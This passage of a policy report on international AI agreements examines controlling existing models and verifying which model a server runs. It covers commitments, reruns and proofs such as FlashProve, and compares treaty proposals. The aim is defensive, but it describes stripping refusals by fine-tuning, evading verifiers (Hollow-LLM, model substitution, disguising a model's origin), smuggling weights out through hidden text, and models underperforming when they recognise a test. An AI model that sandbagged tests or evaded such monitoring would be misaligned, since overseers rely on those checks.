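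But an official would have to decide whether a change increased capability, often before the developer had made it, and tests can miss abilities or give conflicting results. Licences are also easiest to enforce against companies that apply for them. Someone improving a downloaded model at home has no reason to apply, and unlike a training run of 10²³ FLOP, a better prompt leaves no evidence for an inspector to find. A treaty could combine a fixed cap for everyone with licences for the few companies that run the most capable models on their own servers.

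### Are existing models safe enough to leave running?

A cap on further training leaves existing models in use, so it is enough only if they aren't too dangerous to run. Barnett stated this premise in August 2026, saying that his plan would let people keep running existing systems because these "are not catastrophically dangerous". He defines "catastrophically dangerous" broadly, to include models that could directly cause a catastrophe, substantially help someone develop a model that could, or be modified to do either.

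The evidence on hacking fits the premise less well than when he wrote, mainly because GPT-6.2 Astra has since solved AISI's Zero Energy test. That still isn't a catastrophe, since taking over one company's simulated, undefended network is very different from shutting down a country's power supply.

Biology is less clear. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards in May 2025 because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education make biological weapons. OpenAI took a similar step for its ChatGPT agent two months later. Both companies called these steps precautions and said they had no firm proof of the danger. Their caution is a reason to doubt that old models are harmless, but it isn't evidence that someone could make a weapon with one.

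The premise looks weakest on the second part of the definition. If existing models caused most of the recent speed-up in research at Anthropic, as METR estimated, it is hard to be sure they don't "substantially" help build their successors. Barnett's own paper says nobody knows how to measure whether a system could set off dangerous AI development by itself.

The third part of the definition is a problem mainly for open-weight models. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but researchers have repeatedly removed those refusals by fine-tuning with far less than 10²² FLOP. The draft treaty wouldn't restrict fine-tuning that small. Anyone judging whether an open-weight model is safe to leave in circulation should therefore assume that someone will remove its safeguards.

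None of this shows that an existing model could cause a catastrophe. The premise probably still holds for most of the 50 to 100 models that the drafters had in mind in 2025, but it is much less certain for the best models of late 2026. It also has to hold on the day an agreement takes effect, when "existing models" will include any that developers have finished by then. The treaty's drafters give this as a reason not to wait, since an agreement reached after someone has trained a dangerous model would have to control much more than training.

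### Controlling how people use old models

Once a dangerous model exists, the harm comes from running it, which a training limit does nothing to prevent. Preventing people from running a model is much harder than limiting training because, by Barnett's figures, training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run it. The weights of the largest open models come to about a terabyte. The draft treaty leaves groups of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, and a group of 16 has 1,280 gigabytes of memory, so it could hold such a model.

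Limits on chips would therefore have to become much tighter. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s would need about a month to complete one 10²⁴ FLOP training run, but it could start running 60 copies of a terabyte-sized model the day it received the weights. The Verifier would have to monitor even small clusters, and either detect forbidden work or confirm that the chips ran only approved models. Both would be more intrusive than checks on training, because they involve ordinary users' requests and the answers they receive.

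A model that could automate AI research would also weaken the training limits. Its owner could use it to look for training methods that need less compute, and a training run within the limits might then produce a forbidden ability.

Control over an existing model depends mostly on whether the developer has released the weights. If only a few people have a copy, the authorities might still stop it from spreading, though they would struggle to prove that they had. Once thousands of people have downloaded it, the authorities have no practical way to get it back. The developer can take down the web page and change the licence, but every existing copy will keep working. Barnett rates the release of a dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse, but losing track of existing chips as only difficult to reverse.

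An agreement may therefore need to cover the release of old models even if it covers nothing else about them. A company could train a model before the cut-off date, keep it on its own servers, and publish the weights a year later. A rule based only on the training date would exempt that release. Banning new releases of old weights would affect users little, since they could still use the model through the company, and it would stop the number of uncontrollable models from growing. The best objection is that a ban would entrench a few large companies and deprive outside researchers of models they can study freely.

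### When the US government restricted two existing models

A government has already tried to control the use of models that were on the market. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence to export or transfer Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, or to give any foreign national access to them (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. A US official confirmed the letter to Bloomberg (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

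Anthropic said it couldn't block only foreigners at such short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 that afternoon and gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The demonstration Anthropic reviewed had turned up a few minor software flaws that were already known, and the company said other public models could find them without bypassing safeguards. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, and the government didn't publish its evidence.

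Four members of Congress from both parties asked in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same ability as Fable 5, and whether the department had tested them all against one standard. If other models had it, switching off Fable 5 would have achieved little, because a hacker could have used one of them instead.

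The department eased the controls on 26 June by letting certain trusted organisations use Mythos 5, and lifted them on 30 June. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards for future releases, according to a letter seen by Reuters and quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

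The department's power to do this is doubtful. Mayer Brown points out that the department had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, as distinct from the weights or source code. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting someone use software over the internet isn't an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department authority over remote access, which suggests that lawmakers thought it lacked that authority. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order.

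The episode shows that a government can stop the public from using a closed model within hours. The letter worked that quickly because the models ran on servers that one American company controlled. If the company had already released the models' weights, the same letter would have stopped further downloads at most. The government also acted without a published test for when a model is too dangerous to use, and rival governments would need such a test before they could hold each other to the same rule.

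The department's approach would also be a problem for an international agreement, because the department treated access by foreigners as the danger and verification requires some foreign access. Under the June order as written, a Chinese or even a British inspector would apparently have needed an American licence to test Mythos 5.

### Requiring deletion

Deleting every copy of a dangerous model would prevent anyone from running it. Erased copies also can't be stolen, and a company that deletes a model can't be tempted to bring it back when a competitor gets ahead. If the parties could be sure that every copy was gone, they wouldn't have to monitor small clusters of chips indefinitely.

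Barnett doesn't think others could be sure that a developer had deleted a model. Training a frontier model puts many copies of the weights on different machines, and developers save more copies along the way. Even with tamper-proof logs of the whole run, someone might extract the weights by measuring electrical or other physical signals from the hardware while it ran. This would be easier for the developer than for any outsider, because the developer owns the machines. A company that had erased every copy might therefore be unable to prove it. Barnett concludes that if a developer creates a dangerous model, what it runs should at least be monitored, even if it claims to have deleted the model.

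Deletion also rewards cheating more than the milder options do. If two countries agree to erase their best models and one secretly keeps a copy, that country ends up with the most capable AI in the world. A country that broke a registration rule would gain much less. Governments would probably refuse to delete first unless they trusted each other, in which case they might be content to lock the weights away.

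If a model's weights are already public, an order to delete them would lead universities and companies to erase their copies, while anyone who wanted the model for an attack would keep theirs. Researchers could no longer study the model or build defences against it. A deletion rule makes sense, if at all, only for an unreleased model that one or two companies hold, soon after training and before many people have had access to the weights.

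## Can it be verified which existing models are kept, run or deleted?

Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta, has 400 billion parameters. At four bits each, they take up

400 × 10⁹ × 4 ÷ 8 = 200 × 10⁹ bytes

or 200 GB, which fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail. Copying them to a portable drive at 1 GB a second takes less than three and a half minutes.

A verifier can confirm that a particular machine no longer holds a model's file, or that a monitored machine is running the model its owner registered. Neither check can rule out a copy stored elsewhere, such as on a memory card.

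### Emptying one machine

An owner controls the software on its computer, so the Verifier can't rely on the computer's report that a model was deleted. Instead, the Verifier can disconnect the machine from every network, fill its storage with random data, and then ask for randomly chosen pieces back. Random data can't be compressed, so an owner who kept 200 GB of weights must have discarded 200 GB of the Verifier's data. On a server with 30 TB of storage, the missing data would be 0.67 percent of the total, and 450 requests would have a 95 percent chance of hitting a missing piece. The Verifier doesn't need 30 TB of its own storage, because it can generate the data from a short secret key and regenerate the pieces it asks for.

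At 5 GB a second, filling the server takes about 100 minutes. The result is only as reliable as the Verifier's knowledge of the machine's storage capacity. Solid-state drives keep some spare capacity that ordinary software can't reach, often 7 percent or more. On 30 TB of drives that is about 2 TB, enough for ten copies of Maverick. An inspector worried about this could have the drives shredded, which would cost little compared with the server's chips.

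But the owner could have copied the weights before the inspector arrived. To rule that out, the inspector would have to search every storage device the owner might have used, including any that left the building. So a Verifier can confirm that the owner emptied the machines on a list, but not that no copy of the model remains.

It is easier to show that a developer has kept a model, which an agreement might require so that inspectors can retest it later. At registration, the Verifier prepares a few hundred random numbers and calculates the hash of each one combined with the file. At each later visit, it reveals one number and asks for the hash, which only someone who still has the whole file can calculate.

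### Tying a server to a registered model

If an agreement lets people run registered models, the Verifier needs a fixed reference for each one, called a commitment. It works like the hashes of training records described earlier. The developer splits the weights into pieces, hashes each piece, then hashes the hashes in pairs until only one is left. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses a commitment of this kind, which anyone can recompute from a downloaded open-weight model. For a closed model, the developer has to calculate the commitment without revealing the weights, and the Verifier has to check that it belongs to the right model. Ticong points out in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that a customer who gets the commitment from the company under suspicion learns very little. An international register could supply an independent copy of the commitment.

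Something must then connect the commitment to what the server is doing, and secure hardware is one option. Tinfoil (2026), a company that rents out AI models on secure servers, describes adding to attestation a public commitment to the weights, a mechanism that binds the server to that commitment, and a check that the customer's software makes on every request. This is the vendor's account of its own product. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* announces research on related tools for protecting model weights and users' data.

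Secure hardware adds little computing overhead. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) cites measurements on an H100 in which secure hardware reduced output by 2.9 percent when the chip handled 64 requests at once and by 15.4 percent when it handled one. However, both sides have to trust the company that made the chip, an obstacle that attestation also faces in checks on training.

The Verifier can also reuse the erasure test while the server is working. Eight H100s have 640 GB of memory. If the registered model takes 200 GB and its users' conversations take up to 140 GB, the Verifier can fill the other 300 GB with random data and keep asking for pieces of it. A second model of the same size would then not fit in the chips' memory. But the owner has a reason to overstate how much space the conversations need. The server's main memory and drives could also hold a second model ready to swap in, so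 the Verifier would have to fill those too. The test needs no secret key in the chip, which might make it easier for rival governments to accept.

### Running the same request again

A Verifier that has the registered weights can rerun a sample of requests and compare the replies. However, the same model can give different replies to the same request, because of the rounding differences that also complicate reruns of training. When a computer rounds after every addition, the order of the additions can change the result. If it rounds to four significant digits, (1000 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 1000, because each step rounds back down, while 1000 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 1001. *LLM-42* (2026) attributes the differences between runs to this effect. A server may add the same numbers in a different order depending on how many requests it is handling together.

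Software can force calculations to run in a fixed order, but this gives up some of the parallel work that makes AI chips fast. vLLM and SGLang, two popular programs for running models, have recently adopted this method. Song reports that Verde, a checking system that uses its own library of reproducible operations, slowed inference on a single chip by 58 to 98 percent.

The Verifier can instead tolerate small differences by checking one token at a time. *LLM-42* observes that two runs starting from the same text mostly pick the same next token. Whole replies diverge because one different token changes everything that follows. So the Verifier gives its own copy of the model the actual reply up to each point and checks whether the model would have chosen the token that comes next. Because the Verifier already has the whole reply, it can check all the positions at once, which is much faster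 than generating the reply.

Chatbots usually choose tokens partly at random. The program adds random noise to each possible token's score and picks the token with the highest total. If the provider had to use a random seed fixed in advance, the Verifier can recreate the noise and should get the same token, except where two totals are nearly tied. *DiFR* (2025), by Karvonen and colleagues, checks replies either with a shared seed or by comparing compressed versions of the numbers inside the network.

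According to Song, *DiFR* detected a model compressed to four bits per weight with an AUC above 0.999. This means the test would rate a random sample from the compressed model as more suspicious than a random sample from the original more than 999 times in 1,000. The compressed model is nearly the same as the original, so a completely different model should be easier to detect.

Other methods make more mistakes. SVIP, which trains a small checking model on the main model's internal numbers, misses fewer than 5 percent of substitutions and wrongly flags fewer than 3 percent of honest replies, according to Song's summary. At a 3 percent rate, a service that sends a million replies a day could produce 30,000 false alarms daily. The Verifier therefore shouldn't act on single replies, but it can learn a lot from a small group of them. If the errors are independent, an honest server has about a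 1 in 4,000 chance of getting 5 or more flags in 20 replies, while a server that always used the wrong model would average 19. Occasional substitution is much harder to detect. If the provider swapped the model in 1 percent of replies, the share flagged would rise only from 3 percent to 3.9 percent, and the Verifier would need several thousand replies to detect the change reliably.

All these checks require the Verifier to have the weights, the full text of each request and the random seed. Song considers this a fatal flaw for ordinary customers of a closed model, who have none of them. The Verifier can get the weights of an open-weight model, but the rerun of a closed model would have to take place in a cluster that both sides had secured, and users whose requests were sampled would lose some privacy.

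### Proof without a rerun

A cryptographic proof could remove both problems. The idea behind it is easiest to see with multiplication of matrices, the grids of numbers that do most of the work in a language model. Suppose a Prover claims that A × B = C, where each matrix has 10,000 rows and columns. Doing the multiplication takes about 2 × 10¹² operations. The Verifier can instead pick a random column of numbers r and check whether

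A × (B × r) = C × r

which takes about 6 × 10⁸ operations, over 3,000 times fewer. If C is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ. Modern proof systems extend this kind of random check to every step of a model, and they use commitments so that the Verifier doesn't need A, B or C. Zero-knowledge versions also keep those numbers secret.

The difficulty has been how much computation the Prover has to do. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that VerInf, an earlier system, took 14.3 hours to produce a proof for 1,000 tokens from Llama 4 Maverick. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) found that another system, VeriLoRA, took about 5,000 times as long to prove a 64-token step on a 7-billion-parameter model as the calculation alone took.

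In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype built with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. It proves about 110 tokens a second on one H100, so proving 1,000 tokens from the same model takes around nine seconds. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* reports that the commitment takes 39 minutes per model to prepare and then covers roughly 16 million requests. Solberg's Sable appeared the same month, and the table compares the two.

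| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Main model tested | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion active per token | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters |
| Longest text per proof | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Size of a proof | 19 MB | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check it | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads | 19 seconds on one processor core |
| Proving time compared with running the model | About 72 times per GPU, and 94 times at the heaviest load | 41 to 50 times |
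| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

The overheads have different baselines. Anthropic compared FlashProve with vLLM reading the same text on eight H100s, while Solberg compared Sable with his own software for running the model. Solberg calculates that about 20,000 Sable proofs would leak the model's weights, which is a serious limit for closed models but doesn't matter for models that anyone can already download.

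Even an overhead of 94 times is practical if the Verifier asks for proofs of only some replies. As with missing chips, 300 random checks would probably expose a provider that used an unregistered model for 1 percent of its replies. At FlashProve's speed, proving 300 requests of 1,024 tokens takes about 47 minutes on one H100. The provider must not know which replies the Verifier will choose until it has sent them all. Network taps that record hashes of a data centre's traffic could enforce this.

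FlashProve's other limits would be harder to get around. It works only on mixture-of-experts models, and it reveals the model's architecture, though not its weights. Infobae reports Anthropic's warning that the time needed to generate a proof might leak information about the weights. The team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify that the protocol is secure, but this guarantee doesn't cover the fast C++ software that people would normally use. By default, Solberg notes, a proof covers only one generated token. An optional setting covers the whole reply, and Ticong reports no measurable loss of speed.

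The most awkward limit is that FlashProve proves statements about a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers and always picks the most likely token, whereas companies serve models that round decimals and choose partly at random. Anthropic's researchers scored 192 replies that ordinary software had produced, and none matched the whole-number version at every position. In one set of texts, the two versions' most likely tokens differed at 6.8 percent of positions. If those differences were independent, a 100-token reply would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching throughout. An honest provider running a normal model would therefore nearly always fail a check that required every token to match.

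An agreement could solve this by requiring providers to serve the whole-number version itself. Users would lose some quality. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B has the same top-ranked token as the original at 86 percent of positions. For two newer Qwen models, however, scores on a general-knowledge test and a mathematics test stayed within 1.7 percentage points of the originals' scores.

Other researchers try to reduce the computation needed or accept normal rounding. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) has the Prover commit to the results of every layer and then prove only a few. In one run on Llama-2-70B, the Prover proved 5 of 163 blocks, and Song counts 3 of these as randomly chosen. Three random checks would catch a Prover about 88 percent of the time if it had faked half the blocks, but only about 2 percent of the time if it had faked one.

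A method by Song, an independent researcher, checks randomly chosen steps of the model's normal calculation and allows for rounding at each one. In his tests, it rejected none of 1.85 million honest blocks. But with his default settings, a provider could replace just under half the tokens in every reply and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth of the tokens would take 2,073 samples per proof instead of 315. The defaults make sense for catching a company that serves a cheaper model to save money, but they wouldn't stop a party that wanted only one forbidden answer in a thousand.

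### What else the machine was doing

A valid proof shows that the registered model could have produced a reply, but not which chips produced it or what else those chips did. Song states this limit for his own system, whose proofs show that someone has a valid record of the calculation. A data centre could answer customers with a registered model while running a forbidden one on another rack, so checks on inference need the same accounting of chip-hours as checks on training.

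An attack called Hollow-LLM could make that accounting wrong. A Prover could register a model that looks very large but fill much of it with zeros or simple patterns, so that calculating its replies takes far less work than its size suggests. The proofs would still be valid, and the Prover could use the spare chip time for something else. A Verifier who could examine the weights at registration should be able to spot blocks of zeros, but might miss subtler patterns. Timing the model on a trusted cluster with efficient software would be a more direct test.

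### Is the tested model the one in use?

Safety testing is of little use if the developer later serves a different model. Commitments can link the tested model to the served one. Before testing, the testers calculate a commitment from the model's weights, which they later publish with their results. After release, the Verifier picks replies from the service and either reruns them or asks for proofs against the same commitment. Anthropic lists this as a possible use of FlashProve, along with helping regulators who allow companies to serve only approved models. Its post, quoted in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026), adds that such proofs could help in "verifying compliance with AI pacing requirements". Speakers at the *AViD Workshop 2026* thought real-time proofs for frontier models were becoming plausible in the coming years.

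The Verifier should choose which replies to check from all those the service sent, not just the replies to its own questions, because a provider that could recognise an inspector's account could send that account to the tested model and everyone else to another. If the Verifier can see only the replies, and not the weights or proofs, it can use statistical tests to compare them with a reference sample. But Song cites evidence that these tests fail when the provider substitutes 20 percent of replies or fewer.

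Changing a model's settings or tools can make it more capable without changing its weights, so the register would also have to include the hidden instructions, the tools and the amount of reasoning allowed. Song's design commits to hidden prompts and sampling rules as well as weights. None of these checks will detect a model that underperforms only when it recognises a test, because the tested and deployed versions will be identical.

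### Recognising a model's descendants

Changing a single weight changes a model's hash. If an agreement restricts further training of old models, an owner could alter a registered model slightly and present it as a different one. A Verifier therefore also needs a way to recognise models derived from registered ones.

Where it can examine both sets of weights, a comparison is straightforward. It can treat each model's weights as a long list of numbers, a and b, and calculate

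similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

where a · b means multiplying the lists number by number and adding up the results, and |a| is the length of a in the geometric sense. Identical lists score 1. Two unrelated random lists of a million numbers usually score within about 0.002 of zero. Fine-tuning that moved the weights by a tenth of their length in an unrelated direction would leave a score of 0.995. Even noise as large as the weights themselves would lower it only to 0.71, and would ruin the model. In this idealised case the error rate is practically zero. Real models that different companies trained separately may share some patterns, so the Verifier would first have to measure how similar known strangers are.

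Someone trying to hide a model's origin would do better to rearrange it. The order of the units in a layer is arbitrary, so shuffling them reorders the weights without changing the model's answers. The Verifier can undo the shuffle by comparing every unit in the layer with every unit in the original. For a layer of 10,000 units, that takes 100 million comparisons, which a computer can do easily. The owner can also rotate the numbers passing between layers and build the reverse rotation into the next set of weights. Solberg does this to Qwen to reduce rounding errors, not to hide its origin. A direct comparison would probably fail to connect his version with the original. But rotation preserves the angles between lists of numbers, such as those that represent different words, so the Verifier can compare the angles instead.

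These comparisons can't show which of two related models came first, because both may descend from a third. Dated commitments would help establish the order. The comparisons also fail for distillation, since the student can start from random weights, so the Verifier would have to look for similar patterns in the two models' outputs. SVIP's error rates don't apply here, because SVIP checks whether a reply came from one exact model, and a student is a different model from its teacher. A student may also have picked up its teacher's patterns from AI-written text on the internet without its developer intending it.

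### Making theft slow

An agreement that relies on closed models staying closed has to prevent theft, because no register covers stolen copies. A thief who controls a server could send the weights out as ordinary files, but a limit on outgoing data slows this down. At the cap discussed earlier, 100 kilobytes a second for each rack, sending 200 GB would take 23 days.

The thief could also hide the weights in normal replies by choosing between equally plausible words, a technique called steganography. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes rerunning replies to prevent this. If the Verifier knows which tokens an honest server could have produced, given the seed and normal rounding, the thief can hide data only where honest runs might differ. The paper tests the method on open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion parameters.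 *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) addresses the same problem with statistical tests that let the Verifier check the evidence continuously without causing more false alarms.

This gives more protection the less text leaves the building. By the earlier estimate for Google, a rack of 100 H100-equivalents sends out about 20 kilobytes of text a second. If 1 percent of that text could carry hidden data, which is roughly what current prototypes allow, stealing a 200 GB model through one rack would take 32 years. But Google had about 30,000 racks' worth of chips, and a thief who controlled all of them could steal the model in about nine hours, or in 39 days if the Verifier cut the leak to 0.01 percent. The thief could also halve these times by compressing the weights to two bits each, though this would make the model somewhat worse.

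Limiting outgoing data works well against someone who has broken into a few servers, but poorly against a company or government that wants to leak its own model. As with network taps, someone also has to guard the doors, and the limits do nothing about copies that left before they were in place.

### Copies in private hands

Every check in this section requires either a machine that the Verifier knows about or an owner who cooperates. There is neither when someone downloaded an open-weight model before the agreement and runs it at home. The four-chip AMD server that runs DeepSeek-V4-Flash draws a few kilowatts, about as much as an electric oven, and can run the model offline once the weights are on it.

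Websites that host models could remove them and check new uploads for files with the same hash or similar weights, which would make new copies harder to find. The sites' records would also show roughly how often people had downloaded a model, but not how many copies they had since made or passed on by hand.

The Verifier also can't trace such a person's outputs back to the model. If police found malware that they suspected an old model had written, they could test whether that model was likely to produce the code. But to rerun the exact request, they would need the prompt and the random seed, which the owner might not have kept or could quickly delete. The same code might also have come from another model, or from someone who edited the output by hand. Police would have a better chance of finding the server through a seller's records or a person who had seen it.

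## Where do current proposals draw the line, and what does each leave out?

Four proposals from 2025 would ban training runs above a fixed amount of computation, but their limits differ by up to a factor of a thousand. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, sets the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Al Ramiah and colleagues, sets it at 10²⁵. *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* both set it at 10²⁷ and would require a licence above 10²⁵. *How to Catch a GPU* tabulates the limits and policies of all four.

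Three more designs appeared in 2026. Plan A, from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, would have the United States and China regulate AI together and let it advance slowly. Daley considers an agreement whose parties would warn each other of large training runs. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies publish how they divide their computing power between research and other work.

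| Proposal | Future training runs | Existing chips | New chips | Existing models | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP, approval above 10²² | Find every group above 16 H100s and monitor it | Track from the factory | May run, with further training capped at 10²³ FLOP | Monitored at declared sites |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Ban above 10²⁵ FLOP | No listed search for hidden chips | Cap production, track chips, control exports | No separate training limit | Checks on cloud customers |
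| *A Narrow Path* | Ban above 10²⁷ FLOP, licence above 10²⁵ | Registry, satellites, power data | Registry | Licence for changes that add capability | Limit on processing speed might apply |
| *Keep the Future Human* | Ban above 10²⁷ FLOP, licence above 10²⁵ | Registry, but no listed search | Track production | No separate training limit | Limit on processing speed might apply |
| Plan A | Joint regulation, with slow growth allowed | Trace through sales records | Licensed buyers only, with a cap on growth | Permitted models may run, with no hunt for open-weight copies | Checked first, before training |
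| Advance warning | Declare runs above an agreed size | Counted if on the agreed list | Counted if on the agreed list | Not covered | Not covered |
| Compute accounting | No limit, but companies report research computing | Counted if the company uses them | Counted if the company uses them | Use logged, not restricted | Logged |

### What the four bans would catch

Any of the four bans should catch a developer that used a large registered data centre for a forbidden run. They differ more in how they deal with unregistered chips. *How to Catch a GPU* found that proposals generally put more effort into watching known sites than into finding hidden ones, and it lists no measure for finding hidden chips in the proposals by Al Ramiah and colleagues or by Aguirre.

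That gap matters more under the lower limit. An owner of 10,000 undeclared H100s could complete a 10²⁵ FLOP run in about a month, and none of the measures listed for Al Ramiah and colleagues' plan includes a search for them. The plan's production caps and export controls would only make it harder to buy more. The same chips would need a hundred times as long to reach Aguirre's limit.

*A Narrow Path* would search with satellites, aircraft and power data. It would also ban processing speeds above 10¹⁹ FLOP a second, equal to about 10,000 H100s at full speed, while Aguirre would allow ten times as much. If these limits apply to each training cluster, the fastest legal cluster would need about eight years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP under *A Narrow Path* and about ten months under Aguirre's proposal. The speed limit in *A Narrow Path* would therefore be its main barrier to training runs of that size.

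Both proposals with a 10²⁷ FLOP threshold would let a developer repeat DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pre-training, which took just under 10²⁵ FLOP, without a licence. MIRI's draft would forbid it. It is also the only one of the four proposals with a numerical cap on further training of existing models, and the only one that would move chips into monitored buildings. It would still miss a person who runs an old model on 16 H100s or fewer.

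### Plan A

The AI Futures Project is a research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. *AI 2040* describes a scenario in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence (AI smarter than humans in every way) until 2040. *AI 2040* recommends this course but doesn't predict it. In the scenario, all AI research becomes public, dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and they then build more capable systems slowly and in the open.

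The deal described in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* would cover both existing and new chips. Factories could sell only to licensed customers, and both countries would take part in the audits. Investigators would trace existing chips through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The planners estimate that this would find 98.5 percent of them.

The remaining 1.5 percent could be about 4.7 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2028, roughly three-quarters of what the five leading AI developers used at the end of 2025. This assumes that cumulative sales, which reached 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, keep growing 2.5-fold a year, to about 310 million.

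Plan A's defence is that a covert project using smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the legal ones, according to a summary by Rodriguez and Cox. The plan would let the production of computing power grow up to fourfold a year. *Plan A by AI 2040* gives an American cap of 5 billion H100-equivalents in 2032, about a thousand times the hidden stock in the calculation above. MIRI rejected this kind of argument, based on the small share of chips that are hidden, for its own treaty. The argument works better for Plan A, which lets the legal projects keep advancing. But Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* reports that the plan also pauses development for a couple of years, during which a hidden project could catch up.

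Plan A is more lenient about existing models. After 2030, large companies in the two countries could no longer produce new open-weight models, but nobody would search for the old ones. The plan would therefore miss someone running an open-weight model from 2029 at home.

### Warnings and accounts

Daley's agreement is for two countries that intend to keep competing but fear being surprised. Each country would have to declare any training run above an agreed size before it began. Companies would keep records that are hard to alter unnoticed. A joint secretariat would compare these records with lists of chips and could ask to visit a site if the two didn't match.

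This would catch a large secret run on listed chips. It would not stop a dangerous run that a country had declared, and it would miss a run on old chips that were never listed. It would also leave out finished models, so when the agreement took effect, one country could already have a much stronger model than its rival knew about. That seems a serious omission for an agreement meant to prevent surprise, though a confidential exchange of test results might partly address it.

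Dean and Larsen, who also worked on Plan A, want to check whether a company has moved computing power away from making its models more capable. The company would log every job on its chips, recording the hours used, the chip type, who started the job, and the code or model involved. AI systems and human reviewers would sort the jobs into categories. The company would then publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 projects chosen at random from those it claimed did not add capability. An outside auditor would check the result.

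In one example, a company with no restrictions uses 66 percent of its computing power for capability research. Under an agreement to slow down, it uses 20 percent for that research and 51 percent to serve customers.

Dean and Larsen say their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to look for loopholes. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 percent, even under heavy pressure to cheat. That would be accurate enough to tell 66 percent from 20 percent, but far too coarse to enforce a ban on single runs. If the 6 percent refers to all of a company's computing power, a company with a million H100s could hide the work of 60,000 of them, enough for a 10²⁴ FLOP run in half a day.

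The accounts would expose a company that promised to slow down but quietly gave the chips back to its researchers. They could miss work on outside computers that the company left out of its log, or capability research labelled as something else. A chip's age wouldn't matter, since the log covers whatever the company uses. Companies would also record whether answers written for customers later become training data, which would expose some of the distillation that a FLOP limit misses. The proposal wouldn't restrict the use of existing models, which would probably increase as companies moved chips from research to serving customers.

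### Secrets

The wider an agreement's coverage, the more its inspectors learn. According to Daley, even a series of harmless-looking reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computers are. A rival could combine the reports with satellite images and job advertisements, and store them until it had better AI to analyse them. Some clusters run intelligence or military work alongside commercial jobs.

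He proposes monitoring that lets the inspected party check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He concedes that nobody knows whether this could work against a determined state. It would probably be harder at existing sites, which weren't designed for such monitoring. MIRI's draft starts with inspectors physically at the chips, with the aim of needing fewer of them as the chips' security features improve. Old chips that can't support those features might need inspectors for as long as they run.

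Plan A would have every company publish its research methods, so that an inspector would have fewer secrets to steal. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* supports this, arguing that people could then learn which developments are dangerous and stop them.

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that researchers might publish a method efficient enough to build superhuman AI on modest hardware, and wanted limits on what they could share. Another replied that if only the American and Chinese governments knew such a method, each could secretly run it. Other participants pointed out that Plan A is meant to slow work on algorithms and get most of its progress from larger training runs. Even so, each published improvement would let the owner of a hidden chip do more with it. A regime that publishes its research therefore has more reason to search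 for old chips than one that keeps it secret.

### Surveillance and power

Several critics of Plan A compared its chip rules to an "Orwellian dystopia" or a "global panopticon". Scott Alexander replied in his Astral Codex Ten post *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that the United States already regulates medicines such as Xanax in much the same way. Factories and pharmacies register with the government, submit to inspections and prove that they are secure. The rules cause a good deal of paperwork and occasional shortages for doctors and patients, but they haven't created a police state. He argues that chips should be easier to regulate because fewer and larger companies make them.

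Alexander is persuasive about chip factories and the biggest data centres. The comparison with pharmacies supports checks on new chips better than a search for old ones, because pharmacies record the pills they sell but nobody searches homes for pills sold earlier. Most existing AI chips are in large data centres, so a search could begin there without entering private homes. But it would become more intrusive as it moved on to universities, small companies and clusters of 16 chips, and even more intrusive if the Verifier also looked for copies of models.

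Plan A would also eventually let either the United States or China halt its chips' work at any time, using software on the chips. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains at length how to make computing visible to governments but has no procedures for making decisions. This gap matters more as coverage widens, because whoever decides would control more of the world's computing.

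Defenders reply that each country would regulate its own companies while the others verified the results, so there would be no single global regulator. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's writers, adds that openness makes it harder for a small group to gather power. Openness may restrain a company better than a government. MIRI's drafters admit that their treaty opens some paths to authoritarian rule, though they think the present course is riskier.

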